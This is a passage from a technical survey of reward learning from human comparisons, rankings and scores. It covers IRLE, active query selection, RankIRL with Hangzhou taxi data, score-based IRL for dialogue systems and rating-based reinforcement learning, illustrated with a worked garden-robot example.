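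The proof, slightly condensed, starts from the fact that w* satisfies every constraint and so stays in the region throughout. When the algorithm stops, let π* be the policy that the evaluator rates highest among the optimal policies of the vertices, with feature expectations μ*. Any vertex v has an optimal policy π_v among these, with feature expectations μ_v. The evaluator rates π* at least as highly as π_v, and the algorithm stopped because every vector in the region already satisfies the corresponding constraint, so v·μ* ≥ v·μ_v. But π_v is optimal at v, so v·μ* ≤ v·μ_v. The two values are therefore equal, and π* is also optimal at v.

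The same argument applies at every vertex. The conditions for a policy to be optimal are linear in the reward, as in Ng and Russell's inequality, so a policy that is optimal at every vertex is optimal everywhere between them, including at w*. On the edges, two policies can tie, and the tie-breaking rule may select the worse one. Strict preferences exclude those edges from the region, and da Silva and colleagues avoid them in practice by averaging the vertices.

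The theorem doesn't bound the number of questions, though it is finite because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the evaluator, who must never make a mistake, must rank policies by a weighted sum of features, and must use the same features as the learner. One wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights. If the garden's owner picks B over A by mistake, the robot concludes that b < 2a, and no later answer can restore b = 3a.

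### Three rescue robots

Da Silva and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated building with rooms, staircases and one-way doors. A robot had to carry a victim to any exit. The three features were steps taken, doors crossed and uses of the stairs. Doors and stairs were penalized because using them can worsen the victim's injuries.

The Crawler robot could use stairs and push doors open. The Puller could push or pull doors but could not climb stairs, and the Walker could neither climb stairs nor open doors. The evaluator was a program with fixed weights, so it met the theorem's assumptions exactly. In objective 1, the penalties for a step, a door and a staircase were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, which made some doors worth crossing. In objective 2, they were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and no door was worth crossing.

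The Walker needed 3 queries for each objective. The Puller needed 28 and 15, and the Crawler 15 and 10. Each robot learned the best policy for itself. The experimenters then gave every robot the weights that the others had learned. The results for objective 2 were as follows, with values closer to zero being better:

| Source of the weights | Queries | Walker's value | Puller's value | Crawler's value |
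|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's true weights | – | −0.774 | −0.768 | −0.681 |
| Learned by the Walker | 3 | −0.774 | −0.870 | −0.793 |
| Learned by the Puller | 15 | −0.774 | −0.768 | −0.681 |
| Learned by the Crawler | 10 | −0.774 | −0.774 | −0.681 |

The Walker's weights made the Puller about 13% worse than its best and the Crawler about 16% worse. For objective 1 the losses were smaller, at roughly 1% and 3%. The Walker never crossed a door, so comparing its policies could not reveal the penalty for crossing one. Three queries are just enough to compare each pair of starting corners once, and the Walker's final weights were almost equal (0.338, 0.333 and 0.329), close to the centre of the triangle where the search began. The Crawler's weights also made the Puller a little under 1% worse in objective 2. Da Silva and colleagues explain that the Crawler's best policy there never used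 the action for crossing between rooms, so its search stopped making queries sooner. The other seven of the twelve transfers between robots caused no loss.

Some of the successful transfers relied on incorrect weights. The Puller and the Crawler recovered the penalty for a door relative to a step fairly well. The true ratios were 1.5 and 3, while the Puller estimated 1.5 and 2.8 and the Crawler estimated 1.6 and 3.8. But the Puller estimated the penalty for stairs at less than twice that for a step, when it was six or seven and a half times as large. The error did no harm because the building's layout was symmetrical and the penalty for stairs did not affect any robot's best policy. It could have mattered a great deal in a building where a long ramp offered an alternative to the stairs. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm guarantees a good policy for the environment in which the robot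 learned, but not a good estimate of the evaluator's weights.

### Judging what the robot does

A person can watch individual runs but not a feature expectation, and some runs may go badly by chance. A footnote in the 2006 paper mentions the more general case in which the evaluator observes the behaviour directly, and the same researchers worked on that case next.

Da Silva, Lima and Reali Costa (2007), in *Eliciting preferences over observed behaviours based on relative evaluations*, introduced PEOB-RS, an algorithm that learns from pairwise judgments of observed behaviour. They showed that it converges towards an optimal policy as the number of trials of each behaviour tends to infinity. It worked in a random grid environment, and the learned reward transferred to a more realistic simulation of a Pioneer robot, but they wrote that it required "too many evaluations".

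*Extração de preferências sobre comportamentos observados*, a companion paper by Da Silva, Lima and Costa, explains why random outcomes make pairwise questions harder to use. Its example is an automatic pilot that drives a passenger to work. One route always takes 60 minutes. Another takes 40 minutes on normal days and up to two hours after an accident. A passenger who ranks single trips will put 40 minutes above 60 and 60 above 120, but this ranking doesn't determine which route to take. The classical remedy in decision theory is to ask the passenger to compare lotteries, such as a sure 60 minutes and a gamble between 40 and 120. An agent that can only show real behaviour can do something similar by driving one route for a week and the other for another week, then asking which week was better. The answer shows which week had the higher total utility, provided that each day's trip counts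 independently of the rest.

The agent and the evaluator may also see different things. If they share a sensor, they agree on every run. If they have separate sensors of the same kind, they agree only on average, so the agent must repeat behaviours or allow for the difference in its model of the answers. If the evaluator judges by features that the agent doesn't measure, da Silva and colleagues find no direct way to relate the evaluator's answers to the agent's observations. Da Silva's doctoral thesis on the same problem, *Extração de preferências por meio de avaliações de comportamentos observados* (2009), developed solutions for restricted versions of it. The thesis also examined the constraint that an agent can only demonstrate behaviours that the environment allows, although it can ask a person to imagine any two outcomes. One of the thesis's methods lets the agent replan partway through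 a demonstration.

### Choosing which question to ask

A pairwise answer carries at most one bit of information. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration records a person's action at every time step, while a comparison records one choice between whole trajectories. If the answers also take time and may be wrong, there is good reason to choose the questions carefully, which is the subject of *active learning*.

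In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) choose the question that removes the most volume from the space of possible weights. If answers are never wrong, the ideal question eliminates half of the remaining region whichever answer is given, so ten such questions would leave less than a thousandth of the original volume. Their method constructs the two trajectories for each comparison, subject to the dynamics of the vehicle or robot, instead of selecting them from a list. In a driving simulation, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that chose questions passively or did not construct their own. They also tested it with people.

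When answers may be wrong, an answer should make some weights less likely without eliminating them. The learner keeps a probability distribution over w and updates it with Bayes' rule after the person gives answer q to question Q:

P(w | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, w) P(w)

The volume that an answer removes is then the total probability that it takes away before the learner rescales the distribution to sum to 1. Suppose that the learner, averaging over its uncertainty about w, expects the person to pick the first option with probability p. That answer would remove a volume of 1 − p, and the opposite answer would remove p. The expected volume removed is

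p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is greatest, at ½, when p = ½.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this criterion. If both options are the same trajectory, the person picks each half the time whatever the true weights are, so p = ½ and the question gets the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing. They suggest that volume removal works in practice only because the optimisation is difficult and the software usually settles on a different question that is a local optimum.

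Even when the options differ, volume removal can favour questions that people struggle to answer. In one example, a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to move while it collects plates, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. The question that splits this range in half is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can tell these speeds apart.

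Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the question with the greatest *information gain*, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about w. They show that it can be written as

H(q | Q) − E_w[ H(q | w, Q) ]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(q | Q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and E_w[H(q | w, Q)] is the person's own average uncertainty when answering. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict and the person can give with confidence.

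The garden shows the difference between the two criteria. Suppose the robot knows that a = 1 and believes that b is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Suppose also that the owner's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring a route is a logistic function of the difference in cost. The scores for four possible questions are:

| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
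|---|---|---|
| A or A? | 0.50 | 0 |
| A or B? | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B or C? | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| A or C? | 0.09 | 0 |

Information gain, unlike volume removal, can distinguish the useful question, A or B, from the pointless one, A or A. The best question yields only 0.16 bits here because the costs of A and B differ by just 1 under either value of b, and an owner this prone to error would answer wrongly about 27% of the time.

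Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose one question at a time without planning ahead. For a finite list of possible questions, and ignoring sampling error, they show that this greedy approach obtains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the optimal sequence if it asks log(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, asking about three times as many guarantees 95% of the information. Under their stopping rule, the robot asks another question only if the question's expected value outweighs the burden of asking it. In simulations, their method learned faster than volume removal, and in tests with a Fetch robot, people reported that its questions were easier.

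Choosing each question can be slow, and a person has to wait while the robot computes. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) select several questions at once. This shortens the wait, but the later questions in a batch cannot be based on the answers to the earlier ones.

Information about the weights is not always useful. Once the robot knows that b is at least 2a, learning whether it is 3a or 100a won't change its route through this garden. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013), in *Interactive Robot Education*, use a criterion more closely tied to the robot's performance. Their robot demonstrates a few behaviours, the expert states a preference, and the robot picks its next policy by "expected utility of selection", roughly how good the expert's favourite is likely to be once the new policy is added to the options. Their model allows for experts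 who make mistakes or lose interest. Whether to aim for information about the weights or for performance depends on whether the robot will use the reward only where it learned it.

### When no policy fits the question

A learner might work out that the most informative comparison would involve a behaviour with particular feature totals, say 3 steps and no flowerbeds. It then has to find a policy that produces them, and there may not be one. The general problem is to find a policy π with μ(π) = x, given an MDP and a target vector x. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger had earlier shown this to be *weakly* NP-complete, which leaves open the possibility of fast methods when the numbers involved are small. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) proves that it is *strongly* NP-hard, so it stays hard even with small numbers.

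Their proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a search for a policy. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. The MDP has one feature for each variable, and the target is zero for every feature. Each run proceeds like this:

- From the start, the agent moves to a randomly chosen clause.
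- The policy picks one of the three conditions in the clause to rely on. If the condition requires a variable to be true, that variable's feature falls by 1. If it requires the variable to be false, the feature rises by 1.
- The agent moves to a state for that variable, where the policy either adds 1 to the feature (setting the variable to true) or subtracts 1 (setting it to false). The run then ends.

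If the policy relies on x being true and sets x to true, the two changes cancel. If one clause relies on x being true and another on x being false, the changes for one of them don't cancel, because the policy can set x only one way. All the features therefore average zero only if the policy's settings satisfy every clause, so a fast method for reaching the target would also solve 3-SAT.

This hardness result applies to deterministic policies, because the argument depends on the policy having one fixed setting for each variable. Burchfiel and colleagues also allow policies that choose actions at random, and for those the reduction fails. If two equally likely clauses rely on opposite values of x, the policy can choose each value with equal probability at x's state, and the average will be zero whether or not the clauses can all be satisfied. In a known MDP, finding a random policy with given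 feature expectations is a linear program over occupancy measures, which standard software solves efficiently.

The restriction still matters for an evaluator who watches single runs. If the robot tosses a coin between routes A and B, the owner still sees only one of them in each run. The methods for selecting questions avoid the problem in different ways. IRLE compares only policies that are optimal for some weights, which an ordinary planner can find. Sadigh and colleagues search directly over trajectories, and other methods choose from a pool of recorded runs.

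### Newer models and larger problems

Information gain depends on the model of how people answer, which recent work has made more detailed. Like similar methods, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a person compare two trajectories, but it drops the assumption that the person weighs every feature equally carefully each time. It gives each feature in each question its own number β, which controls how strongly that feature influences the predicted answer. The robot sets these numbers before it asks, based on which features it expects the person to attend to, and then picks the question with the greatest information gain. This lets the robot learn about one feature at a time, but if it guesses wrongly about the person's attention, it will attribute the answer to the wrong feature.

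Other researchers have dropped the weighted sum of features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, represent the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that doesn't fix the form of the function in advance and that represents uncertainty about it. A neural network can also represent the reward, but a probability distribution over all its parameters is too large to update after each answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) first trains the network on a small set of answered questions, finds the few directions in which its parameters varied most during training, and keeps a distribution over those directions only. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking uncertain quantities, updates this distribution after each new answer, and the learner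 uses the updated distribution to choose the next question from a pool. The method can't represent uncertainty in any direction that the initial training did not explore.

Some systems collect feedback on smaller pieces of behaviour. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent finishes an episode, then requests feedback from a crowd on only the state-action pairs it is most uncertain about.

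The same problem arises on a larger scale with language models, where the pairs are written responses instead of routes. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also uses a weighted sum of features as the reward, but takes the features from the internal representation of a frozen language model. The learner selects questions in batches of 50. One test checks whether the resulting reward picks better responses than a reward trained on randomly chosen questions, when each chooses from sets of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models judge the responses, so the test measures agreement with those models and only indirectly with people.

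Careful selection of pairs may matter less for language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. The selection rule picked prompts on which the model was uncertain, then filtered the pairs of responses by the difference in their estimated rewards. Random choice was competitive with this rule when both used the same number of labelled pairs, probably because a well-trained model already produces varied and relevant responses, so a random pair is often worth judging. A robot choosing among arbitrary trajectories lacks this advantage, because many of the possible pairs differ in ways that reveal almost nothing about the reward.

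## Learning from ranked groups and scores

In IRLE, an evaluator compares two policies at a time, and the learner has to keep producing new policies to compare. An evaluator can often give more information in one sitting by sorting a collection of behaviours into groups or scoring each one. The behaviours can come from anywhere, including records of people who did the task badly.

### Sorting demonstrators into ranks

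Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, use demonstrators of unequal skill. An expert avoids the bad parts of an environment, so her behaviour may not show how bad they are, which they prove with a small example. Less skilled demonstrators do enter those parts. The method, RankIRL, takes demonstrators sorted into k ranks, from worst to best, and looks for weights w that give everyone in a higher rank a higher value w·μ than anyone in a lower one.

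Many weight vectors may manage this, so RankIRL looks for one that keeps the ranks far apart. The number w·μ places each demonstrator at a point on a line. Between each rank r and the rank above it, the program sets two thresholds on that line, ℓᵣ and uᵣ, so that rank r lies below ℓᵣ and rank r + 1 lies above uᵣ. In the space of feature expectations, each threshold is a hyperplane (a flat surface) at right angles to w, so all 2(k − 1) of them are parallel. The quadratic program is:

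minimise Σᵣ (ℓᵣ − uᵣ) + κ Σ (ξ + ξ′)

subject to

- w·μᵢ ≤ ℓᵣ + ξᵢᵣ for every demonstrator i in rank r
- w·μⱼ ≥ uᵣ − ξ′ⱼᵣ for every demonstrator j in rank r + 1
- ℓᵣ ≤ uᵣ ≤ ℓᵣ₊₁
- ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and no ξ or ξ′ is negative

The first sum makes the total of the gaps uᵣ − ℓᵣ as large as possible. The cap on the length of w stops the program from widening the gaps by scaling up all the weights. The slack terms ξ and ξ′ let a demonstrator fall on the wrong side of a threshold, with a penalty of κ per unit of distance. Without slack, one badly ranked demonstrator could leave w = 0 as the only solution, which gives every demonstrator the same value.

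Shashua and Levin introduced the program in *Ranking with Large Margin Principle* and used it for problems such as predicting a viewer's ratings of films. In their analysis, κ also limits the number of exceptions to at most 2(k − 1)/κ. Castro and colleagues set κ = 1 in all their experiments, which allows up to four exceptions when there are three ranks. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's search, RankIRL learns the weights without solving any planning problems.

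### The garden by ranks

Suppose the garden's owner puts route A in the top rank, B in the middle and C at the bottom. With penalties a for a step and b for a flowerbed, the two gaps are:

- A over B: (2a + b) − 4a = b − 2a
- B over C: 7a − (2a + b) = 5a − b

With no slack, neither gap can be negative, so b must again lie between 2a and 5a. The gaps sum to 3a, and b cancels out because raising it widens one gap by as much as it narrows the other. To maximise 3a while a² + b² ≤ 1, the program makes b as small as the ranking permits, which gives b = 2a. A and B then have the same total penalty, even though the owner ranked A higher.

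Shashua and Levin also describe a version that maximises the narrowest gap. As b grows relative to a, the gap between A and B widens and the gap between B and C shrinks, so the narrowest gap is widest when the two are equal:

b − 2a = 5a − b, so b = 3.5a

This is much closer to the true ratio of 3, and it leaves A clearly ahead. In the second garden, where walking around the flowerbed takes four extra steps, the robot would now cross it, as the owner would. But an owner with b = 2.1a or b = 4.9a would have given the same ranking, and the method would have produced the same estimate. The ranking only limits b to between 2a and 5a, and the margin rule chose the value within that range.

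Allowing slack can make the result worse. With κ = 1, the program's best choice in the garden is a = 1 and b = 0, which puts B first. The gap between B and C is then 5, and A falls 2 below B, so the slack penalty is 2. The net gain of 3 exceeds the 1.34 available without slack. Here κ has to be at least 2.2 for the program to reproduce the owner's ranking. This example is extreme because each rank has only one route, so a single exception affects a third of the data.

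### Taxi drivers in Hangzhou

Castro and colleagues applied RankIRL to taxi drivers looking for their next passenger. They had a year of GPS records from 5,000 drivers in Hangzhou, China, logged about once a minute, and used the weekdays of one month. They ranked drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, assuming that drivers whose taxis are rarely empty know where to look. They then took ten drivers for each of three ranks.

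The road network had 2,203 segments, each with one state per direction of travel, and each state had its own feature. That meant 4,406 weights, too many for the researchers' computers, so they divided the city into areas with at most 130 weights each, solved the program for each area and combined the results.

The learned reward was high for places such as bus stations and hospitals. It was also high for the airport, although the best drivers did not spend much time there. It was low for mountain roads where few people wait for a taxi, and for the city centre. Castro and colleagues connect the city centre's low reward with an earlier finding that successful drivers do not always search where demand is highest, because traffic there is heavy.

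These results look sensible on a map, but Castro and colleagues did not test whether a driver who followed them would find passengers sooner. Thirty drivers are few for fitting up to 130 weights, so the margin rule must have determined much of the result. The program also caps the length of w separately in each area, so the weights for two areas may not be on the same scale.

The ranking here came from an objective measure. When Castro and colleagues tried to learn good routes to a destination, they struggled to find a reliable ranking. They used the slack terms to find and remove drivers who seemed out of place, and they say this greatly improved the preliminary results. This is a reasonable way to catch errors, but it would also remove a correctly ranked driver whose skill the features don't capture. The work dates from 2011, when the conference now called NeurIPS rejected it. Castro posted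 it almost unchanged in 2019, with a preface saying he would not submit it for review in that form.

### Turning ratings into comparisons

Ratings from people can also serve as ranks. *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) proposed an algorithm that learns a reward from rated conversations, using only the order of the ratings. *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora* (Sugiyama, 2016) describes the method and its tests in full.

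The aim was to create an agent that listens attentively. The data consisted of 1,259 conversations between 10 listeners and 37 speakers, with each sentence labelled as one of 32 dialogue acts, such as a greeting, a question or an expression of sympathy. The speaker's acts served as states and the listener's as actions. Two annotators who had not taken part in the conversations rated each conversation from 1 to 7 by how much they would have felt heard as the speaker.

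Sugiyama gives two reasons for not using these ratings directly as rewards. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, but the step from 2 to 3 on such a scale need not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. Annotators may also give different numbers when they have the same opinion. The algorithm therefore works like this:

1. Start with a guess at the reward for each transition between the speaker's acts, and use it to estimate the value of each possible reply, looking two steps ahead.
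2. Add up these values along each conversation to get a simulated rating.
3. Find the pairs of conversations that the simulated ratings put in the wrong order, and change the reward so as to raise the better conversation relative to the worse one.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

Rating each conversation once produces many comparisons. In one experiment, Sugiyama took 500 rated conversations, added 200 randomly generated sequences with the lowest rating, and obtained 149,515 pairs with different ratings. IRLE requires new comparisons in every round, which Sugiyama considers infeasible for dialogue.

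In the harder of two tests, the algorithm learned from one annotator's ratings and predicted the other's. Its simulated ratings had a correlation of 0.20 with the second annotator's, almost equal to the 0.21 between the two annotators' own ratings. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method that used the ratings as rewards reached 0.07. Maximum-entropy IRL could use only the 113 highly rated training conversations, and its correlation was about zero.

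The other test casts doubt on Sugiyama's suggestion that the algorithm could stand in for a human judge. When Sugiyama kept only the conversations on which the annotators' ratings differed by at most one point, the correlation between the annotators rose to 0.82 and the algorithm's to only 0.36. The near-tie in the harder test seems to reflect low agreement between the annotators, who put only 63% of pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. Using order alone removes differences in how people use a scale, but not differences of opinion. The tests also used recorded conversations, so nobody had talked to an agent trained on the learned reward.

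### Fitting the reward to scores

Score-based IRL uses the size of the differences in quality between trajectories as well as their order. A judge gives each complete trajectory one score, which the learner treats as a noisy estimate of the trajectory's return. El Asri, Geist and colleagues analyse this method in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Burchfiel and colleagues also analyse it and call it DM-IRL, for "distance minimisation".

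Let fᵢ be the discounted feature totals of trajectory i, and vᵢ its score. If scores are returns, then vᵢ is w·fᵢ plus some error, and estimating w is a linear regression. The least-squares solution is

ŵ = argmin_w Σᵢ (vᵢ − w·fᵢ)² = ( Σᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ )⁻¹ Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ

The formula on the right comes from setting the derivative to zero, which gives Σᵢ fᵢ(vᵢ − w·fᵢ) = 0, and solving for w. With d features, the inverse exists only if d of the trajectories have linearly independent feature totals, meaning that none of these totals is a linear combination of the others. The learner needs a model of the environment only for planning, which it does once, after it has the reward.

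In the garden, two scores are enough. If the owner gives A a score of −4 and B a score of −5, then

- from A: −4a = −4, so a = 1
- from B: −2a − b = −5, so b = 3

These are the true values. The owner's walks along route A showed only that b ≥ 2a, and her ranking of all three routes showed only that b lies between 2a and 5a. The result depends on which two routes are scored, though. Scores for A and C would reveal a but not b, since neither route crosses a flowerbed.

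### How far off the reward can be

El Asri and colleagues assume that the trajectories are independent draws from one distribution, and that each score is the true return plus noise that averages zero. With d features, n trajectories and noise of typical size σ, the regression's squared prediction error exceeds the lowest possible by something on the order of σ²d/n. The squared error of the learned reward, averaged over states, is at most that excess times λ_M/λ_m. λ_m is the average squared size of the trajectories' feature totals in the direction where they are smallest, and λ_M is the average squared size of single states' features in the direction where they are largest. If no trajectory crossed a flowerbed, λ_m would be zero and the bound would not limit the error.

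The squared loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks at the same rate, d/n, with an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² and another for how much the states the policies visit differ from those used to measure the reward's error. Since these are squared errors, halving the error itself takes about four times as many trajectories. For 100 features and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires at least 5,900 trajectories even in the most favourable case.

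In practice the method needed fewer trajectories. El Asri and colleagues generated 50 random MDPs with 100 states and one feature per state, and chose actions at random to produce trajectories. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each return, which could range from 0 to 10, and rounded the result to a whole number. The loss fell towards zero as the number of trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000. With 500 trajectories, the method worked well when the noise was low and got steadily worse as the standard deviation of the noise rose to 5.

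Burchfiel and colleagues make no assumption about where the trajectories come from, so they bound the worst case instead of the average. Let δ be the largest error in any of the judge's scores, and let ε be the largest difference between a score and the regression's prediction of it. The predicted return of every scored trajectory is then within δ + ε of its true return. The same is true for any weighted average of their feature totals, because averaging cannot make the largest error larger. The set of all these averages is the *convex hull* of the scored trajectories. Suppose it contains the feature expectations of both the truly best policy, π*, and the policy that is best under the learned weights, π̂. Then:

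- the true value of π* is at most its predicted value plus (δ + ε)
- the predicted value of π* is at most the predicted value of π̂, because π̂ is the best policy under the learned weights
- the predicted value of π̂ is at most its true value plus (δ + ε)

Putting these together,

value of π* − value of π̂ ≤ 2(δ + ε)

The convex-hull condition is demanding. The value of any point in the hull is a weighted average of the scored trajectories' true returns, so at least one of those trajectories must have a return as high as the best policy's average. The condition therefore fails if the judge has seen only poor runs. Burchfiel and colleagues also give a more general result, in which the prediction error for a policy is at most α(δ + ε), where α is the total weight needed to build the policy's feature expectations from the scored trajectories. They say that everything in the bound except the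 scoring error is easy to calculate afterwards. This is true for the policy the learner found, but the learner can't calculate α for the truly best policy because it doesn't know which policy that is.

### Coarse and noisy scores

Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on a satellite photograph divided into 1,350 squares. They gave road a reward of 10, grass 1, dirt 0, shrubs −5 and trees −10, and a program scored random trajectories by their true returns plus some error. In the simpler tests, the learner had five features, which were estimates from pixel colours of how much of each terrain type a square contained. In the harder tests, it had about 63,000 general-purpose image features and at most 30 trajectories. Ordinary regression has no unique solution with fewer trajectories than features, so they used LASSO, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights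 and so sets most of the weights to zero.

| Scores | Features | Trajectories | Share of the best policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 5 levels | 5 | 30 | over 0.8 |
| Wrong by up to 100% | 5 | 9 | almost 0.8 |
| Exact | about 63,000 | 30 | over 0.88 |

With the large set of features, performance stayed good when scores were wrong by up to about 12%, and then dropped noticeably.

The last column makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Before computing it, Burchfiel and colleagues raised all the rewards so that the lowest was zero. On that scale, a robot that stayed on dirt forever would earn half as much as one that stayed on the road. The errors were also independent and equally likely to go either way, so they tended to cancel. Errors from a judge who is always too harsh on one kind of behaviour would not cancel, however many trajectories she scored.

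They also tested whether the learned reward transferred to new terrain. Three simulated demonstrators crossed the left half of the photograph. One got permanently stuck among trees, another had an even chance of escaping at each attempt, and the third moved in a random direction half the time. All three chose a wrong direction at a quarter of their steps. The learner received only their trajectories and scores, not a model of how they moved. It then planned on the right half for a robot that moved reliably, and Burchfiel and colleagues report that it did well there.

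### Booking an appointment

El Asri and colleagues applied score-based IRL to a spoken dialogue system that negotiates an appointment. People who had used such a system rated 1,734 conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers fitted a model to predict these ratings from the number of turns, the number of times the system failed to understand an utterance, its average speech recognition confidence, and how well the appointment suited both sides. They used this model to score simulated conversations in which the system acted at random. They then learned a reward from the scores, trained a policy on that reward, and compared this policy with one written by hand.

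| Policy | Predicted score | Turns | Speech rejections | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 conversations | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,000 | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Learned from 1,500 | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The learned policy saved nearly two turns per conversation and accepted appointments that were about 10% less suitable. A designer might not have chosen this trade-off, but the users' ratings implied it. The fitted model predicted only a small improvement in the score, 0.18 of a point. The test used simulated users, so it is unknown whether real users would have rated the learned policy higher.

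### When the scale shifts

Few judges think in returns. The garden's owner might well give marks out of ten instead: 8 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. These marks are exactly 12 minus the true cost, so they are perfectly accurate, but feeding the first two into the regression gives a reward of +2 for every step and +3 for every flowerbed. The robot would then prefer route C, the longest. The remedy is to estimate the constant as well:

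- from A: c − 4a = 8
- from B: c − 2a − b = 7
- from C: c − 7a = 5

The solution is c = 12, a = 1 and b = 3. The learner can add the constant as a feature that equals 1 in the first state of each trajectory and 0 afterwards. This doesn't change which policy is best, but the learner needs one more score. Doubling the spread of the marks would do no harm, because it would only double a and b.

A scale that changes partway through is harder to correct. Suppose the owner scores A and B at −4 and −5, then returns in a worse mood and gives C −9 instead of the −7 it deserves. The least-squares weights become a = 1.22 and b = 2.57, so the ratio b/a drops from 3 to about 2.1, and A is barely ahead of B. Her ranking of the routes hasn't changed, so a learner that used only the order would still correctly conclude that b is between 2a and 5a. Scores are therefore better evidence when one judge marks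 everything to the same standard, or when they come from a fixed measurement. With many judges, or one judge over a long period, the order is safer, though less precise.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles* (Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets, 2020) takes an intermediate approach, in which the expert supplies an "optimality profile", a histogram of how good the demonstrated behaviour is overall, without scoring each piece of it. The learner fits a neural-network reward that produces a matching histogram. In the garden, the profile would show that one route costs 4, one costs 5 and one costs 7, but not which is which. Haug and colleagues therefore add a few ordered pairs or scored trajectories.

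Haug and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander, typically with 10 to 50 pairs and fewer than ten scored trajectories. For the same number of pairs, the learned reward followed the true one more closely with the profile than without it. When the runs came from 100 policies of low to medium quality, though, the lander learned to hover over the landing site without landing. Adding three runs from a near-optimal policy corrected this, which fits the convex-hull condition's suggestion that the judged behaviour should include some good runs. They calculated the profiles from the true reward and left obtaining them from a person to future work.

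### Ratings on a short scale

Much recent work asks for a rating such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". In White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the person rates one piece of behaviour at a time, and the learner treats the ratings as classes to predict. It rescales the predicted returns in each batch to run from 0 to 1 and divides that range into one interval per class. If class i has boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, the predicted probability that a behaviour with rescaled return G gets rating i is proportional to

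exp( −k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁) )

where k sets how sharply the classes divide. The product is negative when G lies between the boundaries, so the exponential is largest there. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on tuning this method, explains that the learner places the boundaries so that each interval holds as many behaviours as the person put in that class. This lets the boundaries adapt to a lenient or a strict rater.

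Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this training pulls every return in a class towards the middle of its interval, even when behaviours with the same rating differ in quality. The garden example has a related problem. If A is rated good, B neutral and C bad, with evenly spaced boundaries, then A and C sit at 1 and 0 after rescaling, and the training pulls B to ½. That gives b = 3.5a, the same answer as making the narrowest gap as wide as possible. The true reward would put B at ⅔.

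Their own method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. It repeatedly draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its class number. A smooth approximation to ranking lets the learner adjust the reward by gradient descent. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards with the lowest possible loss are exactly those that order all the classes correctly, provided that the ratings contain no errors, the model can represent the true reward, and the smooth approximation gives exact ranks. In the garden, these are all the rewards with b between 2a and 5a. Under these conditions R4 never excludes the true reward, but it has no principle for choosing among the rewards that order the classes correctly.

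R4 also allows the classes to change during training. The rater can use several grades of "bad" early on, when nearly everything the agent does is poor, and the learner merges them once better behaviour appears. Kharyal and colleagues relate this to psychological research on how people's internal standards shift.

Other researchers try to use more of the information in a rating. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) adds a regression on the rating's numerical value to the classification, which again assumes that the steps on the scale are meaningful. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the rated behaviours to train the policy directly, pushing it further from those with lower ratings. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gets its ratings from AI models that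 interpret images, so no person has to watch the agent.

Unlike pairwise choices, ratings let a person report that two runs are both bad. Kharyal and colleagues cite findings by White and colleagues that people needed less effort to rate behaviour than to compare it. In Kharyal and colleagues' own study, participants rated behaviour in two robot tasks and reported a low mental workload. Their ratings varied considerably from person to person, but R4 still did better than White and colleagues' method.

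## Comparisons as noisy choices

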